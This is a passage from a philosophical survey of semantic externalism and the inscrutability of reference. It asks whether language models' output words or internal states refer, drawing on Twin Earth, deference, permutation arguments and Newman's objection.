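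The internal version of the sufficiency thesis is true only if neither the physical surroundings nor the community affects reference once internal use is fixed. Putnam uses Twin Earth to argue that the surroundings do affect it, and Burge uses his case to argue that the community does too. Burge's conclusion also applies to more words than Putnam's, since anyone can misunderstand a word and be willing to accept correction.

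This casts doubt on the suggestion that Ana's "cat" has a wider extension than Ben's because she knowingly includes lions. If she would withdraw that judgement after learning how other people use "cat" for pets, she may be more like Bert. Her word would then have the same extension as Ben's, and she would be mistaken about what it includes. The sorting results don't show which is true.

Internalists, who hold that what is inside a person's head is enough to fix reference in any given environment, usually reply that Bert's willingness to accept correction is itself a fact about Bert. He may use "arthritis" for whatever the doctors around him use it for, and this rule is in his head. Schroeter and Schroeter credit David Chalmers and Frank Jackson with a refined version, in which a person's internal state determines what they would judge the word to apply to in any possible situation, given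 ideal reasoning and full information about it. In symbols, internal use fixes a function *f*, and the referent is *f(e)*, where *e* stands for the facts about the surroundings and the community. Bert has the same *f* in both communities, but *e* differs.

The reply explains how internal states contribute to reference, but it requires rejecting the internal version of the sufficiency thesis, because two people with the same *f* are certain to share a referent only if they also share the relevant facts in *e*.

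### Whether a wider notion of use saves the thesis

A defender of the thesis can instead say that use was always supposed to include the speaker's physical and social surroundings, such as the lakes and the doctors. On this world-involving notion, the two Oscars use "water" differently and Bert uses "arthritis" differently in his two communities, so neither case is a counterexample.

The defender still needs a measure on which the Oscars' uses are far apart. The Oscars think the same things, learned the word in the same way and do the same things with the liquid. The only difference is in the liquid's molecules. If this counts as one difference among thousands, their uses are nearly identical on that measure, and the counterexample returns. The defender can avoid this by giving the molecules enormous weight, but then has to explain why they matter so much more than, say, the shape of the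 cups. If the only reason is that molecules affect reference, the thesis becomes trivial.

Even if the defender finds an independent reason, there is still no fixed margin. Imagine a series of planets on which XYZ makes up 0%, 1%, 2% and so on of the liquid that people call "water", and H₂O makes up the rest. Suppose also that the word refers to whichever liquid is in the majority, which simplifies Putnam's condition about "most" of the stuff.

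| Share of XYZ on two planets | Difference | Does "water" have the same referent? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 40% | 39 points | yes, H₂O |
| 49% and 51% | 2 points | no |
| 60% and 99% | 39 points | yes, XYZ |

On a planet with a share of *p*%, the referent stays the same under any change smaller than |*p* − 50| percentage points, so the margin shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 50. The majority rule is crude, and near 50% the word might well cover both liquids, but the referent still has to change somewhere, as in the row of speakers. Earth's share is 0%, far from 50%, which is presumably why nobody worries about this in practice.

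Schroeter and Schroeter describe a version of the world-involving reply that avoids margins. Two thoughts express the same concept if the thinkers have exactly the same criterion for fixing reference and their contexts are alike in the features that matter to that criterion. This guarantees shared reference, but only because the same function gives the same output for the same input. We can't know which features of the context matter unless we already know how reference works. The guarantee also requires an exact match, so it doesn't cover people whose uses are merely similar.

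The world-involving thesis would be informative if it listed outside factors without mentioning reference and claimed that these, together with similar internal use, guarantee shared reference. The factors could include whether the substance two people encountered as "water" was the same, or whether they got the word from the same community. The elm case shows how specific the list would have to be, though. Putnam belongs to one community and thinks of elms and beeches in the same way, yet his words "elm" and "beech" differ in reference because they have separate histories.

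### Links between speakers in place of matching roles

Schroeter and Schroeter propose building a theory of concepts on such histories. They call the usual approach a matching model, because it compares what each thinker associates with a word. On their alternative, the binding model, two thoughts express the same concept if the right causal and historical relation links them. Sharing a concept is then rather like being siblings, which depends on how two people are related and not on whether they look alike.

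Some of these links hold within one person. Someone who thinks about Hesperus, the evening star, at breakfast and again at lunch doesn't have to work out that both thoughts are about the same thing. It seems too obvious to question, and Schroeter and Schroeter attribute this to unconscious mental mechanisms that keep track of a topic. Other links hold between people in conversation, and chains of them connect today's English speakers with earlier ones. Together, the links form a continuous tradition.

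An interpreter normally assigns one referent to a whole tradition of using a word, based on how people have applied it, what in the environment prompted them, and what interests the word serves. Each speaker inherits that referent. Peter and Mary can therefore refer to the same animals by "elephant" whatever they believe about mice. Under the principle of charity, each person's beliefs had to determine the referent separately.

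The link doesn't always preserve reference. Schroeter and Schroeter mention Gareth Evans's example of "Madagascar", which originally named part of the African mainland but came to refer to the island after outsiders misunderstood it. Nobody in the chain noticed a change of topic. The binding model therefore treats shared reference within a tradition as a presumption that other facts can defeat. What those facts are and what exactly the linking relation is remain open problems for the model.

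The model also implies that people with no causal connection to us can't share any of our concepts, however similar their thinking. This applies to everyone on Twin Earth and to Donald Davidson's swampman, an exact replica of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Many people find this hard to accept, but matching models also have an awkward implication, that Putnam and the tree experts he relies on have different concepts of an elm.

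Sharing a reference requires less than sharing a concept. If a distant civilisation that had never met us had a word for H₂O, under the binding model they would not share our concept of water, though their word could still refer to the same liquid. But when two speakers belong to the same tradition, the binding model explains their shared reference without relying on similar use, so it matters whether a language model could belong to the tradition.

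### Whether the words in a model's output refer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply externalism to systems that receive only text. They ask whether the words a model produces refer, and mostly leave aside the separate question of whether the model itself refers, as a speaker does.

They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants happen to trace the letters as they cross some sand. In the other, a student called Luke sends it as a text message. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which said that he proved this result in 1931. In fact Gödel proved it. Luke's message is therefore a false statement about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. Yet Luke has never interacted with Peano, and the only substantial thing he believes about him is true of Gödel instead.

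If Luke's word referred to whoever best fit his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the word's history connects Luke to Peano. The word reached Luke through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano, and the ants' marks have no such history.

Now suppose a language model learns from the sentence Luke read and then produces the same falsehood. According to a common argument, the model's word can't refer to Peano because the model has access only to the forms of words, and form doesn't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in the training text already have histories of referential use, and these can fix reference whether or not the model has access to them. Luke has no access to the history either, and is wrong about it.

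On their account, the question is whether the model belongs to the speech community in the right way. They see some reason to think it does, because models converse in apparently ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument, and they consider several objections.

- Membership might require drawing the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Models ought to be able to manage this, since relations between words are what they learn.
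- Membership might require intentions. Luke intends to speak truly about whoever proved the result, and this doesn't make his word refer to Gödel, so an intention of that kind isn't what fixes reference. A weaker and more plausible requirement is an implicit intention to use the word as others do. Small children seem to meet it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do.
- Without intentions, it might be unclear whether "kiwi" in a model's output means the fruit or the bird. They reply that the surrounding words, or the model's internal vectors, can usually settle this.

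They finish with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and can only exchange text with the outside world through a screen. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people, they suppose, would agree that Izzy can refer to Peano. The case shows that isolation from the world isn't enough to prevent reference. It is less clear whether the case supports the view that language models can refer, because Izzy is a human being who apparently wants to get out, and a sceptic about machine intentions will think his words refer for that reason.

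If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's similar use of words is evidence that it belongs to the linguistic community, but doesn't fix what its words refer to. Their argument also has a Twin Earth version. Suppose the two planets had produced exactly the same text by 1750, and someone trained a model on each planet's text with the same random settings. The two models would be internally identical, but "water" in their outputs would refer to different liquids.

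In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag argues that a word's history is not enough to ground its reference, even for human speakers. He calls the view that history is enough "naive externalism", and notes that Mandelkern and Linzen find it promising without quite endorsing it. Saul Kripke, whose work they build on, didn't hold this view, because on his account each person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from.

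Ostertag's main argument rests on the idea that an explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" and has to cite a difference between the two cases. In a standard example, John has paresis, a disease that develops only from untreated syphilis, and then in only one case out of ten. His syphilis explains why he has paresis and two healthy friends don't, because they don't have syphilis. It doesn't explain why he has paresis and another person with untreated syphilis doesn't, because both of them have syphilis.

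Natural history can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since people on Earth have encountered only H₂O, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Whenever speakers dealt with H₂O they also dealt with oxygen, so the word traces back to both. Appealing to an original naming ceremony doesn't help, because oxygen was present there too.

Ostertag then tries adding deference to chemists. But chemists also use "water" in the presence of oxygen, because there is oxygen in every glass. Even if they use it only for pure samples of H₂O in scientific contexts, we would still need to explain how ordinary speakers defer to just those uses, and a view that does without beliefs and abilities has little to offer as an explanation. Chemists' own usage also varies. Ostertag cites Michael Weisberg's observation that a chemist who wants a warm water bath to heat a reaction accepts a normal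 mix of isotopes, while one measuring the effects of isotopes would mean something more specific.

Ostertag considers the objection that explanations need not be contrastive, and replies that once people have noticed the oxygen, saying that "water" traces back to H₂O doesn't seem to explain anything.

The oxygen argument succeeds against the idea that history alone establishes reference, but it seems less damaging to the idea that a model inherits reference. Whatever made people's word "water" refer to H₂O did so before the model's training began, so the model only needs a link to the community that passes on that reference. Ostertag would ask what makes a link pass on reference, and Kripke's answer was an intention. The dispute therefore returns to whether models can have implicit intentions, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. Ostertag accepts that if models can have them, or if reference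 turns out not to require deference, nothing in principle prevents models from referring, but he doubts that either condition holds.

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position. They argue in part that externalist examples are nearly always names, such as "Peano", or words for natural kinds, such as "water". It is hard to say what "democracy" or "mathematics" would trace back to. Words like "here" depend on the speaker's situation, and a language model doesn't seem to be anywhere in the relevant sense. These gaps limit what Mandelkern and Linzen can have shown, although Burge's version of externalism relies on deference and doesn't need a physical sample at the end of the chain.

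Baggio and Murphy also reject the externalist premise. They hold that people refer to things, using their intentions and mental models of the world, and that words as marks on a screen don't refer to anything. Even if outside facts help settle what someone refers to, they argue, facts about the mind must explain how they do so. In their view, people can communicate because their individual languages overlap enough, which is close to the similarity theories of meaning. They conclude that neither language models nor their words can refer, because the models lack the mental structures that mediate between language and the world.

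They ask what one should say about a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell out English sentences, and they think it is fairly obvious that its fluency would have no philosophical significance. An externalist could agree, on the grounds that the relevant history is missing. The example is therefore no evidence against externalism, and anyone who feels that a model trained on Wikipedia is better off has some reason to think that history matters.

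Baggio and Murphy do want to preserve the standard that reference provides for judging a model's output. If "Peano" in the output picked out nobody, the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna" would be neither true nor false in itself, and readers could judge it only by their own interpretations. Baggio and Murphy suggest that the output can be about Peano, or about electrons, in the sense of having the same subject matter as a person's statement, without the model referring to anything. Readers could then check a model's claims, but the standard would come from human language, and it is not obvious how much this proposal differs from the inherited reference that Mandelkern and Linzen have in mind.

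### Whether a model's internal states have contents about the world

A printed medical textbook contains words that refer to rashes, but the book has no internal states that represent them. Similarly, the history of the word "rash" might be enough for it to refer to rashes in a language model's output, even if the model's internal states represent only patterns in text. Conversely, a state inside a model might represent rashes even if the model never produced the word.

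Mandelkern and Linzen mention Patrick Butlin's view that externalism vindicates reference for chatbots but not for language models. The difference lies in what each system is for. A medical chatbot's job is to diagnose patients and recommend what to do. To do this well, it has to keep track of facts such as whether a patient has red skin on the calf, so it makes sense to credit it with states that represent those facts. A pure language model's job is to continue text, which requires keeping track only of words.

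GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answered 64.3% of the questions in one trivia test correctly. A model could get much the same score by tracking which sentences are common in text, since true sentences tend to be common, so the score doesn't show that GPT-3 represented facts about the world. People used GPT-3 to look up facts, but on this view that use doesn't change the task that shaped it, which was predicting text.

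Deference then explains how the chatbot could have the concepts of a rash and a headache without having had either. If Bert can have the concept of arthritis while misunderstanding what it is, a chatbot that uses our words might have the concept of a headache despite having learned about headaches only from text. To have concepts, it would also have to combine its representations freely. For example, a system that can represent that some skin is red and that a plant is green should be able to represent that the skin is green.

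Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, starts from the internal geometry of text-only models. A structural correspondence exists when internal states can be paired with things in the world so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. For instance, researchers have found that the vectors a model produces for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. Williams argues that a structural correspondence isn't enough for representation, because such correspondences are far too easy to find. The permutation argument is a formal version of a related worry.

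According to the theories Williams draws on, a correspondence gives a state its content only if the system exploits it. In a rat's brain, certain cells are active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. The rat exploits this correspondence if it plans a route by following these links between cells and reaches the food because they match the layout of the maze.

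For a model, this involves two tests. One is whether later processing depends on the relations among the states. Williams describes a brain in which slight differences in neuron colour happen to mirror something in the world. Nothing in the brain responds to those colours, so they represent nothing. There is some evidence that models do better. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick asked language models for the capitals of countries and identified a vector that a model adds at certain layers to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", the model tended to move towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism can't be quite that simple.

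The other test is whether the correspondence explains the model's success. This test is harder to apply because the pattern of capitals and countries in the world resembles the pattern of their names in text, and a model could be exploiting either. Deciding between them requires knowing what counts as success.

Suppose that Poland moved its capital to Kraków but few people had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at the task of naming the capital but succeed at the task of predicting what people write. Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has. Training first rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, whether or not that text is true. Many models are then trained further on people's ratings of their answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Williams argues that this second stage selects answers partly because they are true, which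 gives these models tasks that concern the world.

This step is less secure than it looks, because raters reward what they believe to be true. If they hadn't heard about Kraków, they would reward "Warsaw". The facts arguably still shape the training indirectly, since people's beliefs about capitals are usually right because of the facts. But where raters share a mistake, the training does nothing to make the model track the truth instead of their opinion.

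Williams also proposes an experiment in which researchers would adjust a model's internal geometry to fit either the real relations between countries and capitals or the relations between words that occur together. The two differ for countries such as Australia and Nigeria, because people probably mention Sydney and Lagos more often than the capitals. The adjustment that improved performance more would indicate which correspondence the model exploits.

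A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues comes fairly close. They shifted models' internal states for cities away from the real coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the right country. But they didn't test the rival pattern in text. They also scored answers against the facts, but the models had learned only from prediction, so in Williams's view their task was to produce probable text.

Williams's account is consistent with Twin Earth. The geometry around a model's vector for "water" fits XYZ as well as it fits H₂O. On this account, the model's training and surroundings determine which of the two the vector represents, so two models with identical internal states could represent different things.

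### Models that see and act

Mandelkern and Linzen, like Williams, chose text-only systems because these are the hard case. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding cameras or robot arms would not settle the matter, because taking in images or having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Their theory requires a state to carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain that runs through human writers. Learning or evolution must also have kept the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

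Further training on accuracy can meet the second requirement in a text-only chatbot. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more cautiously, that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may learn to track the state of the board, because this improves its predictions. If so, a system trained only to continue text can represent more than text.

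On the other hand, a model that takes in pixels might represent only patterns of pixels. The model that sorted the 200 photographs, for example, learned from captions, and people often write "cat" under a picture of a plush cat, so its training may never have penalised it for treating toys as cats. Suppose a robot instead got a reward whenever an animal ate the food it put down. Plush toys don't eat, so the training would favour states that respond to live animals. The two cases differ because the robot's success depends on cats instead of on captions.

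Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some recent systems are like the robot, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training combines images, language, the state of the robot's body and records of its actions. In these systems, training keeps at least some internal states because they help bring about a result in the world. Attaching a language model to a separate robot controller does not have this effect, because the history of the language model's own states stays the same.

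Systems that use tools raise a different problem. When a language model searches documents, runs code and stores notes for later, the content might belong to the model, to a planning component, or to the whole loop over time. Anyone who ties content to a history of selection has to identify which of these has that history.

| | What might refer | What decides it | Does the argument assume a text-only system? |
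|---|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | words in the output | the word's history in a speech community | yes, as the hard case |
| Ostertag | words in the output | more than history, perhaps intentions | no, the oxygen problem arises for people too |
| Baggio and Murphy | people, never words or models | mental structures and intentions | only in part |
| Williams | internal states | exploited correspondence and training | yes |
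| Coelho Mollo and Millière | internal states, and outputs they help produce | information and selection | no |

Baggio and Murphy's point about "here" is much weaker against a robot, because a robot has a location, but their point about intentions is unaffected.

Coelho Mollo and Millière add that if a model's states have contents, those contents may not match human concepts. Training might favour a state that tracks something people have no word for but that is useful for prediction or reward. Such a state could respond to nearly all the photographs that Ana would classify as showing cats and still have a different extension from her concept of a cat.

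### How far the thought experiments depend on intuition

Each story depends on a judgement about what someone refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen appeal to what most people would presumably say about Izzy, and Putnam appeals to what "we still say" about elms. Readers who judge differently have no reason to accept the conclusion.

The judgement about water is easier to resist than it first appears. If chemists today don't use the word for exactly one substance, as Weisberg argues, it is hard to be confident that everyone in 1750 did. Perhaps Oscar₁'s word covered both liquids then, or nothing determined whether it did. The elm and arthritis cases don't depend on unknown chemistry, so they are probably better evidence for externalism than the more famous Twin Earth case.

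Schroeter and Schroeter point out that everyday judgments about who shares a concept vary with the purposes of a conversation, and that any systematic theory will contradict some of them. They would choose between theories by how much each explains. Judgments about reference may be somewhat firmer, because they are tied to whether a statement is true. Someone who denies that Bert was thinking about arthritis must also deny that he was wrong about it. Such judgments provide less evidence about language models, because people have had only a few years' practice in judging what machines refer to.

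A thought experiment may support less than its author claims, even when everyone agrees about the case. Readers who judge that "water" on Twin Earth refers to XYZ show what they would say when fully informed about a situation, and internalists count this as a disposition in the reader's head. Twin Earth is therefore compatible with the view that internal use fixes the function *f*, though it counts against the stronger view that internal use fixes the referent by itself.

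The stories also don't show how often speakers who use a word similarly refer to different things. Ana and Ben live on the same planet, drink the same liquid and learned their words from overlapping groups of people, so a close match in their use of "water" is very good evidence that they refer to the same thing. A person and a model may differ in how they learned the word and in what counted as success while they were learning it. Whether these differences often lead to different referents depends on what actual people and models are like.

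## Formal results on what structure alone can fix

The case against internal use has so far rested on judgements about what people like Oscar and Bert refer to. A mathematical test can avoid relying on such judgements. A representation's internal use includes its relations to the system's other representations, and we can calculate how far those relations alone fix what it refers to.

### Matching two systems by distance

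Suppose one system represents the seven days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and another represents the notes A to G in a circle, with G next to A. The distance between two items is the number of steps between them by the shorter route. Monday is one step from Tuesday and Sunday, two from Wednesday and Saturday, and three from Thursday and Friday, just as A is one step from B and G, two from C and F, and three from D and E. The two patterns of distances are identical, but one system is about days and the other about notes. If use consisted only of distances, these systems would match perfectly in use and share no referents.

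There are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 ways to pair the days with the notes. In a pairing that preserves the distances, Monday can go with any of the seven notes, but Tuesday must go with one of that note's two neighbours. These two choices determine the rest. For example, Wednesday must be one step from Tuesday and two from Monday, and only one note fits. So 7 × 2 = 14 pairings preserve the distances.

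An anchor, a pair already known to correspond, reduces this number. If Monday goes with A, two matchings remain, one running forwards through B and C and the other backwards through G and F. Any second anchor rules out one of them, because no other day goes with the same note in both. This works because seven is odd. With twelve months and twelve hours, each arranged in a circle, matching January with 12 and July with 6 still leaves two possibilities, since both directions reach July after six steps.

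A symmetry of a system is a rearrangement of its items that leaves every distance the same. If at least one matching between two systems preserves all distances, there are as many such matchings as either system has symmetries. The circle of weekdays has 14 symmetries. An irregular pattern usually has only one, which leaves every item in place, so two systems that share such a pattern have exactly one distance-preserving matching and need no anchors. This is why researchers can try to match concepts across systems from distances alone.

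When the items are vectors in a *d*-dimensional space, *d* + 1 anchors in general position are enough to fix a rigid mapping of the whole space. A rigid mapping preserves all distances, like sliding, turning or flipping a sheet of paper. A plane needs three anchors that don't lie on one line, and three-dimensional space needs four that don't lie in one plane.

To see why, call the anchor points *a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*_d, and let *x* be any other point, at distance *r*_i from *a*_i. Then |*x* − *a*_i|² = *r*_i² for each anchor. Subtracting the equation for *a*₀ from each of the others removes the squared term in *x* and leaves *d* linear equations:

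> 2(*a*_i − *a*₀) · *x* = |*a*_i|² − |*a*₀|² − *r*_i² + *r*₀²

If the anchors are in general position, these equations have only one solution, so the distances from the anchors determine where *x* is. A rigid mapping preserves those distances, so where it sends the anchors determines where it sends every other point.

The weekdays lie on a circle in a plane, so the rule gives three anchors, but two were enough. The centre of the circle serves as the third, because any matching of all the days with all the notes must take it to the centre of the other circle. The months caused trouble because January, July and the centre lie on one line. For vectors of 1,000 numbers, the rule gives 1,001 anchors, but researchers may need far fewer if the shape of the cloud rules out most alternatives. Distances in real systems never agree exactly, though, and a nearly symmetrical pattern can make a wrong matching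 look almost as good as the right one.

Even a unique matching between two systems doesn't tie either one to the world. Suppose one system represents three towns along a road, at kilometres 0, 3 and 7, and another represents three siblings born in 2000, 2003 and 2007. The gaps are 3, 4 and 7 in both. Only one matching preserves them all, and it pairs the first town with the eldest sibling, although one system is about towns and the other is about people.

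Adding anchors doesn't change this, because an anchor pairs one representation with another. If a researcher knows that both members of a pair refer to the same town, they learned it from something other than the distances.

### Shuffling all the referents at once

W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam showed that one can change what every name and predicate in a single language refers to without changing whether any sentence is true. For example, a language might describe three objects: Felix, a cat; Rex, a dog; and Big Ben, a bell. The name "Felix" can be reassigned to Rex, "Rex" to Big Ben, and "Big Ben" to Felix, with every predicate reassigned in the same way.

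| Expression | Usual reference | Shuffled reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | Felix | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Big Ben |
| "Ben" | Big Ben | Felix |
| "is a cat" | Felix | Rex |
| "is an animal" | Felix, Rex | Rex, Big Ben |
| "is heavier than" | Big Ben than Rex, Big Ben than Felix, Rex than Felix | Felix than Big Ben, Felix than Rex, Big Ben than Rex |

"Felix is a cat" is still true, because "Felix" now refers to Rex and "is a cat" now applies to Rex. "Ben is a cat" is still false. "Ben is heavier than Felix" is true because the new extension of "is heavier than" includes the pair of Felix and Rex. "Every cat is an animal" is true because Rex is in the new extension of both predicates.

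This works for any domain and any permutation *π*, a rule that replaces each object with one object and uses every object exactly once as a replacement. A name that referred to *x* now refers to *π(x)*, and a predicate that applied to *x* now applies to *π(x)*. A simple sentence is therefore true on the new scheme exactly when it was true on the old one. Sentences built with "not" and "and" also keep their truth values, because these depend only on the truth of their parts, and sentences with "every" keep theirs because *π* leaves no object out. Three objects have six permutations, including the one that changes nothing, so this small language has six schemes of reference that make the same sentences true.

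Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, describes Quine's favourite version of the argument, which uses a proxy function. This is a rule that gives each object a stand-in, which can be closely related to the object itself. Richard (2020), in *Inscrutability*, gives the example of taking the German word for "cat" to refer to undetached cat parts, such as a tail still on its cat, and reinterpreting every other term to match.

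Putnam extended the argument to other possible worlds. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, recount his example of the sentence "A cat is on a mat". The example reinterprets "cat" and "mat" according to whether a possible world contains a cat on a mat and whether it contains a cherry on a tree. In worlds that contain both, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees. In worlds that contain only a cat on a mat, the words apply to cats and mats as usual. In the remaining worlds, they apply to kinds of thing that are never on one another. The sentence is then true in exactly the same possible worlds as before. So even a full account of when each sentence would be true doesn't determine what its words refer to.

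The argument is also a problem for the principle of charity. Elephants fitted Peter's beliefs better than rhinoceroses did only because the comparison held the reference of "trunk", "ivory" and "Hannibal" fixed. If the reference of those words can change too, every permutation makes nine of his ten beliefs true, just as the usual scheme does.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that a suitable reinterpretation can make even more of Peter's beliefs true. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, because the words "committed" and "murders" already refer to something. If someone tries to introduce all the words of a language together in this way, almost any consistent set of beliefs comes out true, as long as the world contains enough things. The principle of charity would then favor a deviant scheme on which Peter is right about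 everything, including the mice.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a closely related problem in 1928, and Lewis credits him with anticipating Putnam's argument. Newman was responding to Bertrand Russell's view that people can know only the structure of the external world. *Is Structure Not Enough* quotes Newman's theorem that, for any given structure, the members of any collection of the right size stand in relations with that structure. If people knew only the world's structure, they could therefore learn nothing about it except how many things it contains.

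For example, if we label each of seven coins with a different day of the week, and call two coins "neighbours" when their days are next to each other, the coins have the structure of the week. The neighbour relation is just a list of pairs, and that list exists whether or not anyone writes it down. There are 5,040 ways to label the coins, and each list results from 14 of them, so there are 360 different lists. Any seven things have a weekly structure in this sense.

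The matching of weekdays and notes was more informative because it held the relation fixed, so "next to" had to mean that two notes were literally adjacent. If "next to" may apply to any pairs of notes, every matching preserves the structure, and anchors rule out far fewer matchings.

| Number of anchors | Matchings left if "next to" is fixed | Matchings left if "next to" can be reinterpreted |
|---|---|---|
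| 0 | 14 | 5,040 |
| 1 | 2 | 720 |
| 2 | 1 | 120 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell along similar lines. On the first, people know only that some relations or other make a theory true, so they know only how many things there are. On the second, their knowledge picks out a particular structure, which is far from trivial but still doesn't identify the objects. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that Russell could avoid the objection because he held that people perceive some relations. For instance, someone who can see that one colour is between two others perceives a relation that can't be reinterpreted.

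Research on models often meets this condition. If researchers measure the similarity of colours independently and find that a model's vectors for colour words are arranged the same way, they have discovered a real resemblance. But they chose which relation to measure, and the resemblance doesn't show that the model's states refer to colours, any more than the first town refers to the eldest sibling.

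Putnam's 1980 paper *Models and Reality* shows that fixing part of a language's interpretation does little to fix the rest when relations can still be reinterpreted. Putnam first assumes that observation words such as "red" and "touches" apply correctly to everything people can observe. Theoretical terms can still refer to different things in different models that fit all the observations. He then fixes only people's sensations and finds that even the reference of "cat" and "dog" varies between models.

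### Causal constraints and "just more theory"

An obvious objection is that "Felix" can't refer to Rex because Felix prompted people to use the name. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". If we add the sentence "Felix prompted our uses of 'Felix'" to the small language and shuffle the extension of "prompted" along with everything else, the sentence is true even though "Felix" refers to Rex.

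Lewis replies that this confuses two requirements. The first is that an interpretation must make the causal theory of reference true, which a deviant scheme can easily do. The second is that the interpretation must conform to the causal constraint itself, so that the name refers to what actually prompted its use. Rex did not prompt the uses of "Felix", and reinterpreting "prompted" does not change that.

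Lewis also explains why Putnam's move is so hard to rebut. A sceptic can respond to any account of reference by asking what makes the words of that account refer. The defender can only repeat the account or give another that invites the same question. But the constraint on reference can be real even if nobody can state it in words the sceptic will accept. Lewis thinks Putnam's reply would work only if speakers made their theory of reference true by stipulating it, and he rejects that view. He holds that what people say and think doesn't even determine how their reference is fixed.

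Putnam can be read more generously as asking for a plausible account of causation that singles out one relation instead of many. This demand is fair, and naming the constraint doesn't meet it. But lacking a finished account of causation is a much smaller problem than facing a proof that no account could help.

If Lewis is right, a causal constraint rules out the wildest reference schemes but leaves others open. J. R. G. Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, distinguishes extreme inscrutability, on which "London" could equally well refer to Sydney, from moderate inscrutability, on which "rabbit" might refer to rabbits or to their undetached parts. The constraint would exclude Sydney, which played no part in how most people learned the name "London". It would not exclude undetached rabbit parts, because they were present whenever a rabbit prompted someone to say "rabbit".

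### Natural properties

Lewis himself preferred a constraint on the referents. Most sets of objects are arbitrary, and only a small minority reflect real similarities and differences. He calls these more "eligible" to be what a word refers to. Eligibility comes in degrees. The set of silver things is more eligible than the set of metal things, which is more eligible than the set of green things, and nearly all sets are far less eligible than any of these. For Lewis, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances choosing eligible referents with making what people say true.

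In the language of three objects, this counts against the shuffled scheme, because "is an animal" normally applies to a cat and a dog but after the shuffle applies to a dog and a bell. A more careful shuffle avoids this problem for some words. If there are equally many cats and dogs, we can pair them off and swap each cat with its dog. "Cat" then refers to dogs and "dog" refers to cats, and both are still reasonable classes. But "is asleep" now applies to a cat only if the dog paired with it is asleep, which is a poor way to classify cats.

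A preference for natural properties, like holding "next to" fixed in the circle of notes, excludes most permutations but not the symmetries. In a universe with two identical halves, swapping each object with its double in the other half would leave all the natural classes unchanged, so naturalness couldn't determine whether "Felix" names the nearby cat or the distant one. A causal link between the name and the nearby cat could. Twin Earth raises a similar difficulty. H₂O and XYZ are presumably equally natural, so something other than naturalness must determine which one "water" refers to.

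Lewis's proposal would still help the sufficiency thesis if it worked. The thesis needs gaps between possible referents, so that small differences in use don't change which one fits best. For the model that classified a plush toy and a bronze statue as cats, the class of cat-shaped things fits its responses better than the class of cats does, but cats are probably the more natural class. If naturalness counts for enough, the model refers to cats and misclassified both objects. But Lewis says the trade-off between fit and naturalness is vague, so his account doesn't settle how much naturalness has to count.

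Naturalness also has trouble with everyday categories. Lewis thinks that the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that other classes are natural to the extent that they have short definitions in these terms. But a definition of "cat" in terms of quarks would be very long, and it isn't obvious that every deviant rival would need a longer one. J. R. G. Williams (2005) defends the proposal against the charge that it is ad hoc but argues that it has severe limitations. In *The price of inscrutability* he adds that the proposal fails unless some fundamental properties belong to things much larger than particles. Lewis concedes that undetached rabbit parts seem at most slightly less eligible than rabbits.

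### Requiring a system to use the structure

Another reply, from Williams (2025), is that a correspondence counts as representation only if the system exploits it. This answers much of Newman's objection. For example, seven internal states stand in 360 different circular relations, but if a program moves from one state to the next as each day passes, only the relation that guides those moves matters.

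Suppose the program decides when to unlock a shop, and its states correspond equally well to the days of the week and to the notes of the scale. It succeeds because the shop's customers come on certain days, and notes have nothing to do with it. This explanation relies on the program's relations to customers and doors, so requiring the correspondence to explain the program's success rules out the notes by adding facts about the world to the structure. Like the causal constraint, this requirement also leaves some close rivals in place, since a frog that catches food has usually caught a small moving object as well.

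### Deviant reference in neural networks

Calvo Garzón (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, argues that if minds resemble neural networks, looking at how a speaker's mind works will not exclude deviant schemes. The inscrutability thesis is Quine's claim that there is no fact of the matter about what the terms of a language refer to.

Quine's critics Gareth Evans and Crispin Wright argued that simplicity can be a guide to truth in theories of meaning. On their view, a theory on which "rabbit" refers to rabbits is simpler than one on which it refers to rabbit parts, because the second needs complicated adjustments elsewhere. Calvo Garzón responds with a deviant scheme, based on parts of things, that he claims is as simple in structure as the standard one.

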